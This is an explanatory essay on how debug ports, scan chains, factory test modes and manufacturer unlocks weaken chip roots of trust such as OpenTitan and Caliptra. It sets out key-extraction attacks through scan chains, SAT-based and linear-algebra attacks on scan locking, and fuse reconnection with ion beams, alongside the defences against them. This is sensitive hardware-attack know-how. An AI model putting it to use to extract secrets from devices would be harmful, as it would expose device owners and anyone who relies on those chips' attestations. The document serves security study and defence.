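# Debug ports, test modes and manufacturer unlocks as weaknesses in chip roots of trust

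## Why chips keep test and debug access after they leave the factory

A debug port is a connection through which an outside tool can halt a processor inside a chip and read or change its memory and registers. Most complex chips have one, along with circuits that let factory machines test the silicon itself. Makers use this access to sort good chips from bad before sale and to find out what went wrong when a customer returns one. Because it can also reach the keys and startup code on which the chip's security rests, makers shut most of it off before shipping, usually by burning fuses. A fuse here is a one-time programmable bit that holds a key or a setting and cannot be reset. Many makers also keep a way to reopen the access with a password or a signed message.

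### What the access puts at risk

The root of trust is the small part of a chip that all its other security checks depend on, usually boot code in read-only memory plus secret keys. Nothing underneath checks it. NIST, the US standards agency, describes it in the glossary entry *roots of trust* as a starting point that people trust implicitly.

Caliptra, an open-source root of trust for data-center chips, is a good example because its designers publish so much about it. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia back it through CHIPS Alliance, an open-hardware group. Version 2.0 of the Caliptra specification (CHIPS Alliance, 2025) lists the assets the design has to protect. One is a device-unique secret, which starts as 512 random bits in fuses, different on every chip. The hardware stores the secret encrypted, decrypts it at power-on, derives the chip's identity key from it and immediately wipes the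 decrypted copy. Anyone who learns the secret can impersonate that chip. The fuses also hold hashes (short fingerprints) of the public keys used to verify the firmware's signatures. Boot code in read-only memory checks the keys against these hashes, so its integrity matters as much as theirs. The hashes aren't secret, but an attacker who could change them or make the chip skip the check could run firmware that the maker never signed.

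With these parts the chip can produce an attestation, a signed statement about its identity and state that a remote party can check. CHIPS Alliance requires the statement to reflect whether debug access is open, because some debug modes let an operator read the unencrypted registers of any customer whose work is on the chip. The chip also briefly holds the decrypted device secret in its working storage, which test circuits are designed to read.

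### JTAG, scan chains, self-test and debug

JTAG, the common name for the IEEE 1149.1 serial interface, began as a way to test assembled circuit boards. From the mid-1970s, factories tested boards on a "bed of nails", a fixture of pins that each touched one contact on the board. This became harder as parts moved onto both sides of the board and the gaps between contacts shrank. Bennetts, Ley and Bales recount in *IEEE 1149.1 JTAG and Boundary Scan Tutorial* (2022) that a group of European test engineers proposed in the mid-1980s to put the test points inside the chips. North American companies joined the group, which became the Joint Test Action Group, and the standard followed in 1990.

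Boundary scan places a small memory cell between each signal pin and the chip's core logic. In normal use, the cell passes the signal through. In a test, it can capture the value at its pin, drive a value of its own, or pass its bit to the next cell, so that the cells form a shift register around the edge of the chip. To check a solder joint, a tester loads a 1 into an output cell on one chip and looks for it in an input cell on the next. Boundary scan gives the tester access to the pins and anything connected to them, including a memory chip elsewhere on the board, but not to the logic inside the chip.

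A JTAG port uses four wires: data in, data out, a clock, and a mode wire. On each rising edge of the clock, a 16-state controller reads the mode wire and moves to one of two next states. One path through the states shifts in an instruction, and another shifts data through the register that instruction selected. The register may be the chain of boundary cells, an identification number, or anything else the designer attached. In Microchip's *TAP Controller* documentation for one of its microcontrollers, the same 16-state controller runs boundary scan, memory programming and on-chip debugging. The presence of a JTAG port is therefore weak evidence of how much of the chip it opens.

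Scan chains give a tester access to a chip's internal state. A chip keeps its working state in flip-flops, storage cells of one bit each, and a large chip has many millions. For testing, designers give each flip-flop a second input wired to its neighbor's output. When a scan-enable signal is on, the flip-flops form long shift registers. The tester shifts in a pattern, lets the logic run (often for a single clock cycle), shifts out the result and compares it with the predicted one. Software can generate the patterns automatically because the tester can set almost any internal state directly instead of steering the chip there through its pins. An attacker with access to the scan chains can read nearly every bit of the chip's working state. *Security Challenges During VLSI Test* (Hély, Rosenfeld and Karri) describes attacks that recover a key even when the designer has left the key registers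 out of the chain.

Scan has remained the main test method, although built-in self-test seems to offer an alternative. In self-test, the chip generates its own test patterns and checks the responses, and the outside tester only starts the routine and collects the result. Hély and colleagues consider it, at first glance, the best candidate for lowering the security risk, but they count hardware cost and poor fault diagnosis against it. Google engineers are harsher about random-pattern self-test for logic, which they say takes long, covers too little and is hard to update once the chip exists (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025, *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*).

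Processor debug serves the people who write software for the chip. *Cultivating Security* (Vafaei, Saha et al.) describes the version for RISC-V, an open processor design. A tool connected over JTAG can halt a core, step it one instruction at a time, set breakpoints, read and write registers, and make the core execute instructions the tool supplies. It can also bypass the core and use the system bus to reach memory and other blocks on the chip. A related feature, trace, records which instructions a processor executes, and sometimes the data, while the program runs at full speed. Trace changes nothing on the chip, but the record can reveal a lot about the code and about any secret that determined which path the program took.

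### One chip from wafer to return

OpenTitan is another open-source root of trust, and its documents name the parties at each step of manufacture. The foundry first makes the wafer. Before the wafer is cut, a test machine touches probes to each die (an individual chip on the wafer), opens test mode over JTAG, runs the scan patterns, calibrates the analog circuits and writes an identification number. Test mode is a factory state that relaxes the chip's normal protections so that engineers can check the circuits. The machine also writes unlock tokens, which are secret values or signed messages that the chip accepts as permission to open access. According to OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning*, these early tokens go into each die unencrypted. The machine can then lock the die for the journey to the next site.

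A packaging company cuts the wafer, packages each die and tests it again, using a token to reopen test mode. Key provisioning follows, usually on the same factory floor. A local server attached to a hardware security module (a tamper-resistant box for keys) either generates the device secrets and sends them to the chip encrypted, or has the chip generate its own and reads only the public half of the identity key. Either way, the server signs a certificate for the chip's identity.

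OpenTitan's designers don't trust the foundry or the packaging company to keep device secrets, but they do assume that the two won't collude. Protecting the secrets depends heavily on that assumption. Hély and colleagues had rated the authorized test engineer a limited risk because the most secure chips come from dedicated foundries with security built into the process. That may be true of smart cards, but it doesn't describe a data-center processor that passes through several contractors very well.

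The order of the steps gives some protection. In CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, the tester burns in the tokens while scan access is wide open, then moves the chip to a stage where scan is off, and only then programs the device secret and the key hashes. During the most exposed stage, only the tokens can be stolen. One of them is the token that will reopen the chip if it is returned as faulty, and it is in place before the device secret is programmed.

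Someone at the factory might still copy the secret and impersonate the chip years later. To guard against this, Caliptra has spare fuses that the buyer can program with random bits after delivery. The chip mixes these bits into a second identity that nobody at the factory has seen.

Who provisions a chip depends on how it is sold. Trippel, Munjal and colleagues distinguish three arrangements in *Provisioning Flows for Caliptra Subsystem*. A cloud company that designs its own chips can do all the provisioning itself. A vendor that builds to order can ship chips with the secret inside and leave the buyer to sign the identity certificate on arrival. A vendor that sells on the open market installs the secret and signs the certificate before shipping. That vendor also installs the chip's debug-unlock keys.

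After a chip is sold, different parties need different kinds of access to it. The company that solders it to a board wants boundary scan. Firmware developers want processor debug, ideally without being able to see the keys. The operator of the finished server wants to know whether the chip still computes correctly. If it doesn't, the chip may go back to its maker under a return merchandise authorization (RMA), and the maker's failure analysts want all the access the first test machine had. CHIPS Alliance's access table for Caliptra gives a returned chip the same JTAG and scan access as a die at first test. Rambus' *Debug Access Control* (2018), a short note from a company that sells security circuits, says that makers must disable test features securely before a part ships and be able to enable them securely when a defective part returns. Chips record these stages as life-cycle states in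 fuses.

### Why makers can't leave test access out

An invented example gives a sense of the numbers. Suppose a maker produces 10,000 large dies of 8 square centimeters each, on a process that leaves an average of 0.1 fatal defects per square centimeter, scattered at random. The chance that a die has no defect is e^(−0.8), about 45%. So 4,493 dies work and 5,507 don't. If testing catches a fraction c of the bad dies, the share of bad chips among those the maker ships is

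5,507(1 − c) / [4,493 + 5,507(1 − c)]

With no testing, 55% of the chips sold are bad. If the maker tests only through the ordinary pins and catches 95% of the bad dies, it still ships 275 bad chips, about one in every 17 sold. Mitra and colleagues report that the industry expects commodity compute chips to have 100 to 500 defective parts per million, or fewer, over their lifetime. To get down to 500, the maker in this example can miss only two of the 5,507 bad dies, so c must be 99.96%.

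Chip makers raise yield by building spare units into large chips and switching off the broken ones. This increases the need for internal access, because they have to find out which units are broken. Mitra and colleagues report that factories often regard more than several minutes of testing per chip as impractical, so running ordinary programs for hours can't replace scan.

### Why testing goes on in the data center

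Even with scan, the factories miss more than they mean to. Mitra and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 chips per million in Google's data centers turn out to be defective, at least ten times the industry's target. In the invented example that would mean missing 23 bad dies instead of two. (The comparison is loose, since the Google figure includes chips that were sound when tested and degraded within months.)

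About 1,000 processors per million cause silent data corruption, which is worse than a crash because the program finishes normally with a wrong answer. Across 11 Google platforms, the rate ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million, with no clear improvement in newer generations. A typical bad processor gave about 820,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checking, or roughly one every 51 days. The figure was slightly higher for machine-learning accelerators running training jobs.

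These faults are hard to reproduce on demand. Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026), in *ITHICA*, ran ordinary programs on more than 3,000 suspect or known-bad servers from Google's fleet, adding extra checks that mostly executed an instruction twice and compared the results. They caught 100 defective servers. Among those they analyzed, only one would fail a test that repeats a single instruction. The others needed longer sequences, in some cases whole programs, because the error depended on what the processor had just been doing.

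Chips also go bad after delivery. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 23 GPUs at ByteDance that had silently corrupted data. Testing before deployment had caught a quarter of the cases, and 40% surfaced around a year into service. Zheng and colleagues blame gradual wear, while Mitra and colleagues mostly blame manufacturing defects, some of which take weeks or months to show, and don't expect end-of-life aging to be the cause. Twenty-three GPUs from one company aren't enough to show which explanation is right. On either one, no factory test would have found all of these chips, so operators have to keep testing chips in service. Meta (2025) tests its entire fleet every 45 to 60 days and runs much shorter tests alongside live work in between.

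Much of this work needs no privileged access to the chip. On one heavily used Google platform, crash records and checks in application software exposed 59% of the defective machines, and neither requires a debug port. ByteDance's best method was to replay the training job that had gone wrong. Long test programs, the main method of testing in the field, are also ordinary software.

For scan testing in the field, a server fetches stored test patterns from flash memory and applies them through the chip's own scan chains while other parts of the chip keep working. Amazon, Intel and NVIDIA have each built a version. Mitra and colleagues cite overheads of about 1% in area, 1% in power and 3% in speed, and they acknowledge in a single sentence that the method may have security vulnerabilities. Some scan chains therefore stay usable for the whole life of the product, though circuits on the chip control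 them and no outside tester is attached.

The widest access, which failure analysts need, is used on very few chips. Google sends back fewer than 10% of the defective chips it detects, which on the figures above comes to fewer than 500 per million deployed. The vendor can't reproduce the fault in 36% of those cases. Yet every chip has to carry the access, since defects differ from one chip to the next and nobody knows in advance which will fail. Mitra and colleagues want more failed chips to be properly diagnosed, although these numbers could also be read as a case for removing the access. They give the lack of diagnosis as one reason for the factories' slow progress, along with short test times and chips that degrade only after delivery. They want faster diagnosis, done in the data center from the misbehavior itself. This would considerably weaken the argument for a manufacturer unlock if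 it worked, but they describe it as a research goal.

### The thief and the owner

Two kinds of attacker want to use this access. The first is a thief or spy who has a single device for a short time, such as a laptop in a hotel room or a server in transit, and often has to return it with no sign of tampering. A lock that takes a week in a laboratory to defeat is good enough against this attacker.

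The other attacker is the chip's owner, who can keep it for years, buy ten more to practice on, ruin most of them and hire specialists. Games consoles have always faced this attacker, because the maker's locks are meant to stop the customer. An AI chip that has to send accurate reports to a regulator would face the same kind of attacker, with a bigger budget. The CHIPS Alliance threat model assumes a similar attacker, who has unrestricted use of every connector on the chip, including JTAG, but does not open the package. Open Se Cura, a Google open-source chip project, also lists misuse of test or debug functions among the threats to its design.

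The owner is also awkward to defend against because he has the best claim to test the chip. If it's faulty, it corrupts his data.

Hély and colleagues describe a conflict between security and two properties that test engineers want, observability (being able to read any internal bit) and controllability (being able to set any internal bit). A secret key is safe only if no outsider can read or set the bits that hold it or depend on it. Skipping the tests wouldn't make the key safe, because an undetected flaw can itself be a security hole. If a maker shipped untested chips, some would have defects in the circuit that checks firmware signatures, and nobody would know which ones.

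## Reading secrets through scan chains and factory test modes

Some early thefts through a test port needed no analysis. In *Secure Scan* (2005), Yang, Wu and Karri mention several types of satellite-TV receiver that let anyone read out the decryption keys over JTAG and then watch channels they hadn't paid for.

Leaving the key's register out of the scan chain isn't enough to protect the key, because the key also affects other cells. With a 128-bit key, AES, the current standard cipher, encrypts each 128-bit block by repeating a short scrambling step, called a round, ten times. The steps are public and a single round is easy to undo, so the security depends on the repetition. Between rounds, the hardware usually keeps the half-scrambled message in a register, which is in the scan chain because the factory has to test it like any other logic. An attacker who can use the chain picks a message,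 runs the chip for one round, switches to test mode and shifts out the contents, which leaves only a one-round cipher to break.

### A four-bit cipher

Suppose a cipher handles four bits at a time. Its round XORs the message with a secret four-bit key (XOR gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match), then looks the result up in a public substitution table:

| Input | Output | Input | Output |
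|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 8 | 7 |
| 1 | 5 | 9 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 6 |
| 3 | 14 | 11 | 9 |
| 4 | 0 | 12 | 1 |
| 5 | 11 | 13 | 2 |
| 6 | 15 | 14 | 8 |
| 7 | 4 | 15 | 13 |

Suppose the key is 6. The attacker sends the message 0, runs one round and shifts out 15. Only the input 6 produces 15, and that input is the message XOR the key. The message was 0, so the attacker knows after one message that the key is 6.

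The attack that Yang, Wu and Karri published in 2004 on DES, an older standard cipher, is similar. Pearce, Karri and Tan (2022) rebuild it on a simulated chip in *High-Level Approaches to Hardware Security*. The attacker doesn't know which position in the outgoing stream belongs to which register, because the order of the chain depends on where the cells sit on the chip. But the simulated chip copies the message into its working registers before applying any key, so the attacker sends 64 messages, each with a single 1 in a different place, and notes where the 1 comes out.

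The attacker then recovers the key. Each of the eight DES substitution tables turns six bits into four, so each output has four possible inputs, and one reading leaves four candidates for the six key bits involved. In the example that Pearce and colleagues work through, a second message narrows these to one or two, and a third identifies the right one. The tables work in parallel, so the same three messages recover all 48 bits of the first round's key. The whole DES key has 56 bits, which leaves at most 256 combinations to try.

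AES is harder to attack this way. In the usual hardware design, the chip mixes in two round keys before it stores anything, and a change to one byte of the message spreads over 32 cells. The attacker can find out which cells these are, but not their order.

The example with the four-bit cipher can include the same difficulties. Suppose the chip XORs the table's output with a second secret, 9, before storing it. The scan chain has seven cells in an order unknown to the attacker, and three of them belong to another circuit. The attacker resets the chip before each message, so those three cells hold the same values each time. Across the messages 0, 1 and 2, each of the other four cells changes at least once, so the attacker can tell which cells hold the cipher's state.

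Next he sends pairs of messages that differ only in the last bit, and counts the state cells that differ between the two readings. The second secret affects both readings equally, so it cancels out. The order of the cells doesn't affect the count.

| Messages | Stored states | Cells that differ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0110, 1101 | 3 |
| 2 and 3 | 1001, 0010 | 3 |
| 4 and 5 | 1010, 0111 | 3 |
| 6 and 7 | 0101, 1100 | 2 |
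| 8 and 9 | 0001, 0100 | 2 |
| 10 and 11 | 1000, 1011 | 2 |
| 12 and 13 | 1111, 0000 | 4 |
| 14 and 15 | 1110, 0011 | 3 |

Among pairs of table inputs that differ only in the last bit, only 10 and 11 have outputs that differ in all four bits. So the messages 12 and 13 must have reached the table as 10 and 11, in either order. Since 12 XOR 10 is 6 and 12 XOR 11 is 7, the key is 6 or 7, and a trial encryption shows which.

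In real AES, the count for a pair lies between 7 and 25. Yang and colleagues found that four of the counts (9, 12, 23 and 24) each belong to a single pair of table inputs, so four of the 128 possible pairs reveal a key byte. They estimate that the attack needs an average of 24 chosen messages to locate the cells and 512 to recover the 16 key bytes. These add up to 536, but they give the total as 544. The 512 seems to count each pair as one message, so the real number may be nearer 1,000. Each byte also keeps two candidates, as in the small example. UNSW's *Week 3* (2026), a lecture from an Australian university course, puts the remaining search at about 2^16, or 65,536 keys, compared with 2^128 for an attacker without the scan chain.

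The course assigns the attack as homework. Each student gets an AES core with its own random key and scan chain order, and has until the end of the following week to recover the key. This suggests that the attack takes only modest skill once the student has access to the chain. Getting that access is a separate problem, and most published attacks assume the attacker already has it.

### Why compression didn't help

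A large chip has many short scan chains in parallel, with a decompressor that feeds them from a few input pins and a compactor that merges their outputs. Chip makers adopted this design to save test time and data. *New side-channel attack against scan chains*, by Da Rolt, Di Natale and colleagues, notes that the first scan attacks assumed a single chain, and extends the attack to several chains with compacted responses. Compaction had looked like a defense because it keeps the attacker from seeing individual cells.

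The four-bit cipher shows why merging the outputs fails. Suppose the compactor XORs all seven cells into one bit, which is 1 when the number of ones is odd. The attacker compares this bit for the two messages of a pair. The unrelated cells cancel as before, so he learns only whether the number of differing state cells is odd or even. The first three pairs all give odd. He then uses the public table to work out what each of the eight possible values of the key's first three bits would have produced. Only one gives odd all three times, so after six messages he has all of the key except its last bit. Counting cells took 14 messages because he had to wait for the pair with the telltale count, whereas here every pair rules out some of the possible values.

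A real compactor merges far more cells, and some of them may change for reasons unrelated to the cipher, so the attacker needs more messages. He doesn't need to observe more of the scan output, though. *Security Analysis of Scan Obfuscation Techniques* describes an attack that recovers an AES key by observing one scan cell.

### Wiping the key or keeping it away

All of these attacks need the half-scrambled message to survive the switch into test mode, so a designer can block them by making the chip clear its scan cells at every change of mode. Attackers responded by staying in test mode throughout, and *Defense-in-Depth* (2019) reports that such attacks extracted keys. They work because a scan test includes a clock cycle in which the logic runs normally. The attacker shifts a chosen message into the state cells, lets that cycle perform a round with the real key, and shifts out the result.

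Clearing can also fail because of a design mistake. *CHARGE* (2026), a tool that writes automatic checks for chip designs, found that the AES block in a design from a 2021 hardware-hacking competition could keep encrypting with the old key after a reset. The organizers' list of bugs didn't include this one. A reset that does erase the key can hinder an attacker, who wants the key in place and every run to start from the same state. Yang and colleagues suggest that the attacker skip the reset, load the same message each time and run all ten rounds, which brings the chip to a fixed state with the key still there.

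A defence needs to keep the real key out of the logic whenever scan works. Yang and colleagues proposed doing this with an extra register, the mirror key register, between the stored key and the cipher. The chip powers on in what they call insecure mode, in which scan works, the real key is disconnected, and the tester can put any test value in the mirror register. One command moves the chip to secure mode, which connects the real key and disables scan. Scan returns only after the power is switched off, which clears the registers. The design added 412 gates to an AES circuit of 31,234, or 1.3%, and at most 1.6% in the four versions they built.

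This is a better defence than clearing, because the cipher holds no secret in test mode. However, the chip cannot be scan-tested while it is using its key, and the protection depends on a few control signals. If an attacker forces the scan-enable signal on in secure mode, for instance with a well-timed fault, the old attack works again. Yang and colleagues suggested putting several gates in series, assuming that an attacker can place faults only at random and is unlikely to hit every gate at once. That assumption looks weak today, because attackers can aim a laser.

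Blocking only the end of the chain is also a mistake. *Is Robust Design-for-Security Robust Enough?* (2019) attacks a design that blocks data from being shifted out once the chip has loaded its secret, but still lets the cells shift internally. The attacker finds a cell whose value can affect an ordinary output pin, sets the surrounding cells so that it does, and shifts the secret along the chain until one of its bits reaches that cell and can be read at the pin.

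### Scrambling and locking the chain

Another group of defenses leaves the chain usable but makes the data meaningless to outsiders. The simplest versions put inverters at secret places along the chain. An attacker can reset every cell to 0 and shift the chain out, and the 1s in the output show where the inverters are.

Scan locking replaces the fixed inverters with XOR gates controlled by a secret key, and a tester who knows the key can correct for them. The idea comes from logic locking, in which a designer adds gates so that a chip computes correctly only with the right key. Logic locking is mainly meant to stop a foundry from copying the design, but open scan chains badly weaken it. *Encrypt Flip-Flop* (2018) describes how an attacker can use scan to examine the small piece of logic in front of each flip-flop separately. If that piece contains two locking gates, the attacker has four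 combinations to try.

*ScanSAT* (2019) showed how to recover the scan-locking key. The attacker rewrites the locked chain as an ordinary logic-locked circuit and gives it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for yes-or-no values satisfying a set of logical conditions. The solver looks for an input on which two possible keys would give different outputs. The attacker tries that input on a working chip and rules out every key that would give a different output from the chip's. These steps repeat until no such input remains, at which point any remaining key will work. Azar et al., in *From Cryptography to Logic Locking*, say that this kind of attack on a locked circuit can finish in a few rounds and a few minutes. *ScanSAT* succeeded every time against both fixed and changing keys, and it also worked with compression.

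The attacker needs both a working chip with scan access and its circuit diagram, as Kiyan, Renkes and colleagues (2024) point out in *Through the Looking-Glass*. Someone inside the foundry already has the diagram, but anyone else has to reconstruct it from the silicon, which is slow and expensive.

Designers then made the locking key change on every clock cycle. Limaye and Sinanoglu (2020), in *DynUnlock*, considered this the most rigorous of the scan-locking defenses, and broke it by converting it into a form that the SAT attack could handle. The changing keys come from a linear-feedback shift register, a small circuit that expands a secret seed into a long stream of key bits using only shifts and XORs. In one five-bit example, the first cell holds s0, then s0 ⊕ s2, then s0 ⊕ s1 ⊕ s2, where the s's are bits of the seed and ⊕ means XOR. However long the circuit runs, every key bit is the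 XOR of some seed bits. The attacker can therefore write down one linear equation per reading and solve them simultaneously. *GF-Flush* (2021) did this and recovered keys of up to 500 bits in less than seven seconds, about a hundred times faster than the SAT attacks.

Researchers were still attacking and repairing these defenses in 2025 and 2026, and the attackers were usually ahead. The work on AES with one observable cell broke the three best-known scrambling schemes and five of seven others, but also proposed repairs for two of them. Wu, Dizon-Paradis and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting Dynamically Obfuscated Scan Chain Architecture from DOSCrack*, recovered the seed of a scheme that hides its changing keys with an additional "shadow" chain. Their repair is a nonlinear register, which makes the equations more complex. Their own attack ran for ten days without breaking the repaired scheme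 once the seed was longer than 32 bits.

Judging by the scheme's history, I would not conclude much from the ten days. A SAT attack on the original version had timed out after 20 days, but *GF-Flush* had already solved a shadow-chain design in seconds by using different mathematics.

 

Saha, Nabeel and colleagues broke SCONE, a related, year-old lock (*Security Analysis for SCONE Logic Locking*, July 2026). SCONE hid the circuit behind extra encoded inputs, but the encoding was linear, and they recovered it exactly in every case they tried. They too propose a nonlinear repair.

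Designers of other protections don't necessarily rely on these locks. *ARIANNA* (2025), a tool for hiding part of a design in reprogrammable logic, assumes that the designer will blow fuses after testing or protect the scan chain in some other way. According to Kiyan and colleagues, few makers disable test mode completely, because they could no longer debug and maintain the chip on site.

Even a closed chain can help an attacker who has a failure-analysis laboratory. Kiyan and colleagues used scan access to locate particular cells on the silicon, then read those cells optically while the chip ran normally with test mode restricted. They also reconstructed a locked chain this way. That chain had only six cells and three locking gates, so the experiment shows that the method can work but gives little indication of how much work it would take on a large processor.

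### The reconnected fuse

Smart-card makers had dealt with a cruder version of the problem in the 1990s. Pay-TV companies stored secrets in cards they handed to the public, and pirates sold clones. Anderson and Kuhn warned in *Tamper Resistance* that attackers routinely broke smart cards. Kömmerling and Kuhn reported in *Design Principles for Tamper-Resistant Smartcard Processors* (1999) that since about 1994 pirates had reverse-engineered almost every type of card processor used in European pay-TV.

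Each card chip carried a test circuit that gave a few probing needles access to its internal data and control lines. After testing, the maker usually blew a fuse, a thin strip of silicon, which disconnected the circuit but left it in working order on the chip. Attackers opened the package and bridged the blown fuse with either fine probes or a focused ion beam, a machine that can cut and deposit metal on a chip. They then used the test circuit to copy the entire memory.

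Kömmerling and Kuhn wrote that a complete probing station cost tens of thousands of dollars, or under $10,000 for a patient buyer of second-hand parts. An ion-beam machine cost up to half a million dollars, but laboratories rented theirs out for a few hundred dollars an hour. These prices applied to chips with two layers of metal and features of half a micrometer or more, and a current processor is much harder to work on. Still, an expensive break could pay for itself, because what attackers learned by taking one card apart often helped them develop a cheap attack that worked on every card of the same type.

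Kömmerling and Kuhn concluded that makers should destroy the test circuit. They suggested putting each chip's test interface on the neighboring chip's area of the wafer, so that the saw cuts the connections when it separates the two. Alternatively, essential parts of the circuit could go in the 80-to-200-micrometer-wide strip that the saw turns to dust, so that no ion beam could reconnect them. They named no product that used this advice, so their paper is not evidence of how many makers followed it.

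The method suits a chip that needs no internal testing after it leaves the wafer. A data-center processor needs such testing later, so its maker wants a connection it can close before sale and reopen for a returned part.

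## Closing access with fuses and life-cycle states

The simplest way to close a chip is to burn one fuse that turns off the JTAG port. This leaves no password to steal or guess, but a board factory or repair engineer who needs the port later can't use it.

NXP, a large maker of embedded processors, offers four settings on its i.MX6UL chips. Digi, a company that builds these chips into small computer modules, explains them to its own customers:

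| Setting | What works over JTAG |
|---|---|
| Enabled (the default) | Everything |
| Secure | Everything, once the tool has answered a challenge using a 56-bit key |
| Debugging disabled | Boundary scan only |
| JTAG disabled | Neither debugging nor boundary scan |

Digi rates the last setting as the most secure but advises against it because its factory uses boundary scan and losing it could also interfere with returns. It recommends disabling only debugging. That seems a reasonable trade, since boundary scan doesn't reach the logic inside the chip. Digi can still check the solder joints on a faulty returned module, but it can't halt the processor to see what it was doing.

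The processor works from a copy of the fuse settings in shadow registers, and software can overwrite that copy until someone burns a separate lock. A manufacturer that burns the fuse but not the lock could therefore ship a board whose port can still be opened.

On some Microchip microcontrollers, protected startup firmware controls debug access. According to Microchip's *Secure Debug*, the lock is permanent and allows only boundary scan, but the firmware can open access for one session after receiving whatever proof the customer chooses to require. If the customer has also turned on code protection, the external tool has to erase the chip before it can reach the program memory, so an authorized engineer can replace the program but can't read the old one. Because the chip has to start up before its firmware can open access, this method doesn't work on a chip too damaged to start, which may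 be the one failure analysts most want to examine.

### The states of an OpenTitan chip

Different parties handle a root of trust during its life, and no single access setting suits them all. OpenTitan divides the chip's life into states, and a hardware block called the life-cycle controller records the current state in fuses. The table follows OpenTitan's *Device Life Cycle*. "Back door" means a path into flash memory that bypasses the normal protections.

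| State | What is open | Where the chip can go next |
|---|---|---|
| RAW | Nothing | TEST_UNLOCKED, with a token |
| TEST_LOCKED | Nothing | TEST_UNLOCKED, DEV, PROD or PROD_END, with a token |
| TEST_UNLOCKED | Scan, back door, debug, processor | TEST_LOCKED or RMA freely; DEV, PROD or PROD_END with a token |
| DEV | Debug, processor | RMA, with a token |
| PROD | Processor | RMA, with a token |
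| PROD_END | Processor | No other working state |
| RMA | Scan, back door, debug, processor | No other working state |
| SCRAP | Nothing | Nowhere |

A new die is in RAW because its fuses are all blank. The token that takes it out of RAW is built into the circuit and is the same on every chip. In the first test state, the factory burns in the tokens for reopening a locked die and for moving to DEV, PROD or PROD_END. TEST_LOCKED protects the die while it travels between companies. There are eight numbered TEST_UNLOCKED states and seven TEST_LOCKED states, so the factory can lock and reopen a die seven times before it has to choose a final state.

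The hardware blocks installation of the root key or the RMA token while the chip is in a test state, so the maker installs them later, in PROD, PROD_END or DEV. Most customers get PROD chips, where the processor runs signed code and everything else is off. DEV chips, which can never become PROD chips, are for people writing software for the chip, who need to halt the processor but don't need scan.

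Any working chip can go to SCRAP without a token or the owner's consent, and a scrapped chip does nothing except report its state. This is somewhat concerning because the controller takes requests from software as well as from JTAG. An attacker at the port could physically destroy the chip anyway, but one who took over privileged software might be able to scrap chips remotely.

### Making a flipped bit harmless

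The life-cycle controller sends the other blocks signals that permit or forbid each kind of access. If the signal for scan were a single wire, one flipped bit would turn scan on and open the chip. OpenTitan's *Theory of Operation* specifies four wires for each signal, where 0101 means on, 1010 means off, and every other pattern is invalid. An attacker therefore has to flip all four bits to change a signal from off to on.

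If a signal shuts something down, an invalid pattern is instead treated as "on". For example, some blocks keep a copy of their debug permission so that a debug session can survive a reset, and they must erase that copy whenever the "clear" signal has any value other than "off".

The fuses use a longer code. Since a fuse can only go from 0 to 1, a chip can reach a later state only if that state's code includes every bit the chip has already burned. The state takes up 20 words, each with 16 bits of data and six for error correction. A word steps through a fixed series of values, labeled 0, A, B, K, L and ONE, and each step burns four more bits. Any two states differ in at least two words. The move from PROD to RMA changes all 20, which adds up to 96 fuses for the controller to burn. The codes also rule out moves in the wrong direction. For example, DEV needs one word at A that PROD has already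 taken to B, so further burning can't turn a PROD chip into a DEV chip.

An attacker may try to corrupt the chip's reading of the fuses rather than the fuses themselves. If every bit reads as 0, the chip is in the RAW state, where everything is off. The values for A, B, K and L are random constants that differ from word to word, so a reading from the wrong address is unlikely to form a valid state. Each time it starts, the chip reads the state into registers, then reads the fuses twice more to check it, once forwards and once backwards.

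These measures protect well against accidents. They also increase the number of failures that must occur together for a deliberate attack to succeed, but this benefit is harder to quantify.

### Limiting what the maker can do with a returned chip

OpenTitan has no temporary debug unlock in production, so the maker can regain debug access only through RMA. The maker controls the RMA token, which is different for each chip. Even after a chip is sold, the maker could obtain it from the customer, unlock it and use the keys inside to impersonate that customer. OpenTitan's designers mention this abuse and include two protections against it.

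The first is erasure. The chip can enter RMA only after a hardware mechanism erases the owner's code and data from flash and checks that they are gone. A chip with broken flash might never pass the check, and then the maker presumably can't reopen access to it. Erasure also removes the software that was running when the fault appeared. This may not matter much for a small security chip, but vendors of large processors often can't reproduce a fault even without erasure, and erasing the software would make it harder.

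The other protection is in the way the chip makes its keys. In simplified form,

key = KDF(device secret, state)

A key derivation function (KDF) is a one-way calculation that turns a secret and other inputs into a key. Changing any input gives an unrelated key, and nobody can work back from the key to the secret.

Call the device secret S. In production the chip computes

K₁ = KDF(S, PROD)

and uses K₁ to protect stored data and to derive its identity key. The maker certified the public half of that identity key at the factory. After the move to RMA, the same circuit computes

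K₂ = KDF(S, RMA)

Once opened, the chip can no longer decrypt what it stored under K₁. It also derives a different identity key, so its signatures don't match the old certificate, and a remote party that checks its attestation will reject it. The maker can't restore the old keys by supplying PROD as the input, because the circuit takes the state directly from the life-cycle hardware, and the burned fuses can't be reset.

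In OpenTitan's *Identities and Root Keys*, the inputs to the root-key calculation include a secret built into the circuit, a hash of the boot code, a device identifier and a "health" measurement, which combines the life-cycle state with the debug mode. Open Se Cura also feeds the current state into its root-key calculation.

All of this depends on S staying secret, and its protection looks weaker than the designers suggest. Their claim that the old keys can never be re-created is true of the chip's own key circuit, but RMA turns scan back on while the hardware still supplies the root key to that circuit. An analyst who managed to scan out S, and who knew the other inputs, could calculate KDF(S, PROD) on a laptop. OpenTitan's designers concede a similar point about the test states, where the signals that keep software away from the secrets don't stop someone who abuses scan.

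Whether scan reaches S depends on how the maker lays out the scan chains in a particular chip, which a customer would find hard to check. The owner's keys are safer than the chip's own identity because they also depend on a 256-bit secret in the owner's part of the flash, which the chip has erased by the time scan turns on.

### Giving up the return path

PROD_END works exactly like PROD, except that the chip can never enter RMA. Both the controller's logic and the fuse codes enforce this. Two of the 20 words in PROD_END have the value L where RMA needs K, so moving to RMA would require restoring eight burned fuses.

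A maker that ships chips in PROD_END gives up most of its ability to diagnose them. It can run software on a returned chip and read its life-cycle state, but it can't use scan or debug, and the only state the chip can still move to is SCRAP. Its analysts could still open the package and examine the silicon, which is slow and expensive. Few chips are returned to the maker, but those are the ones that could reveal what the factory's tests missed.

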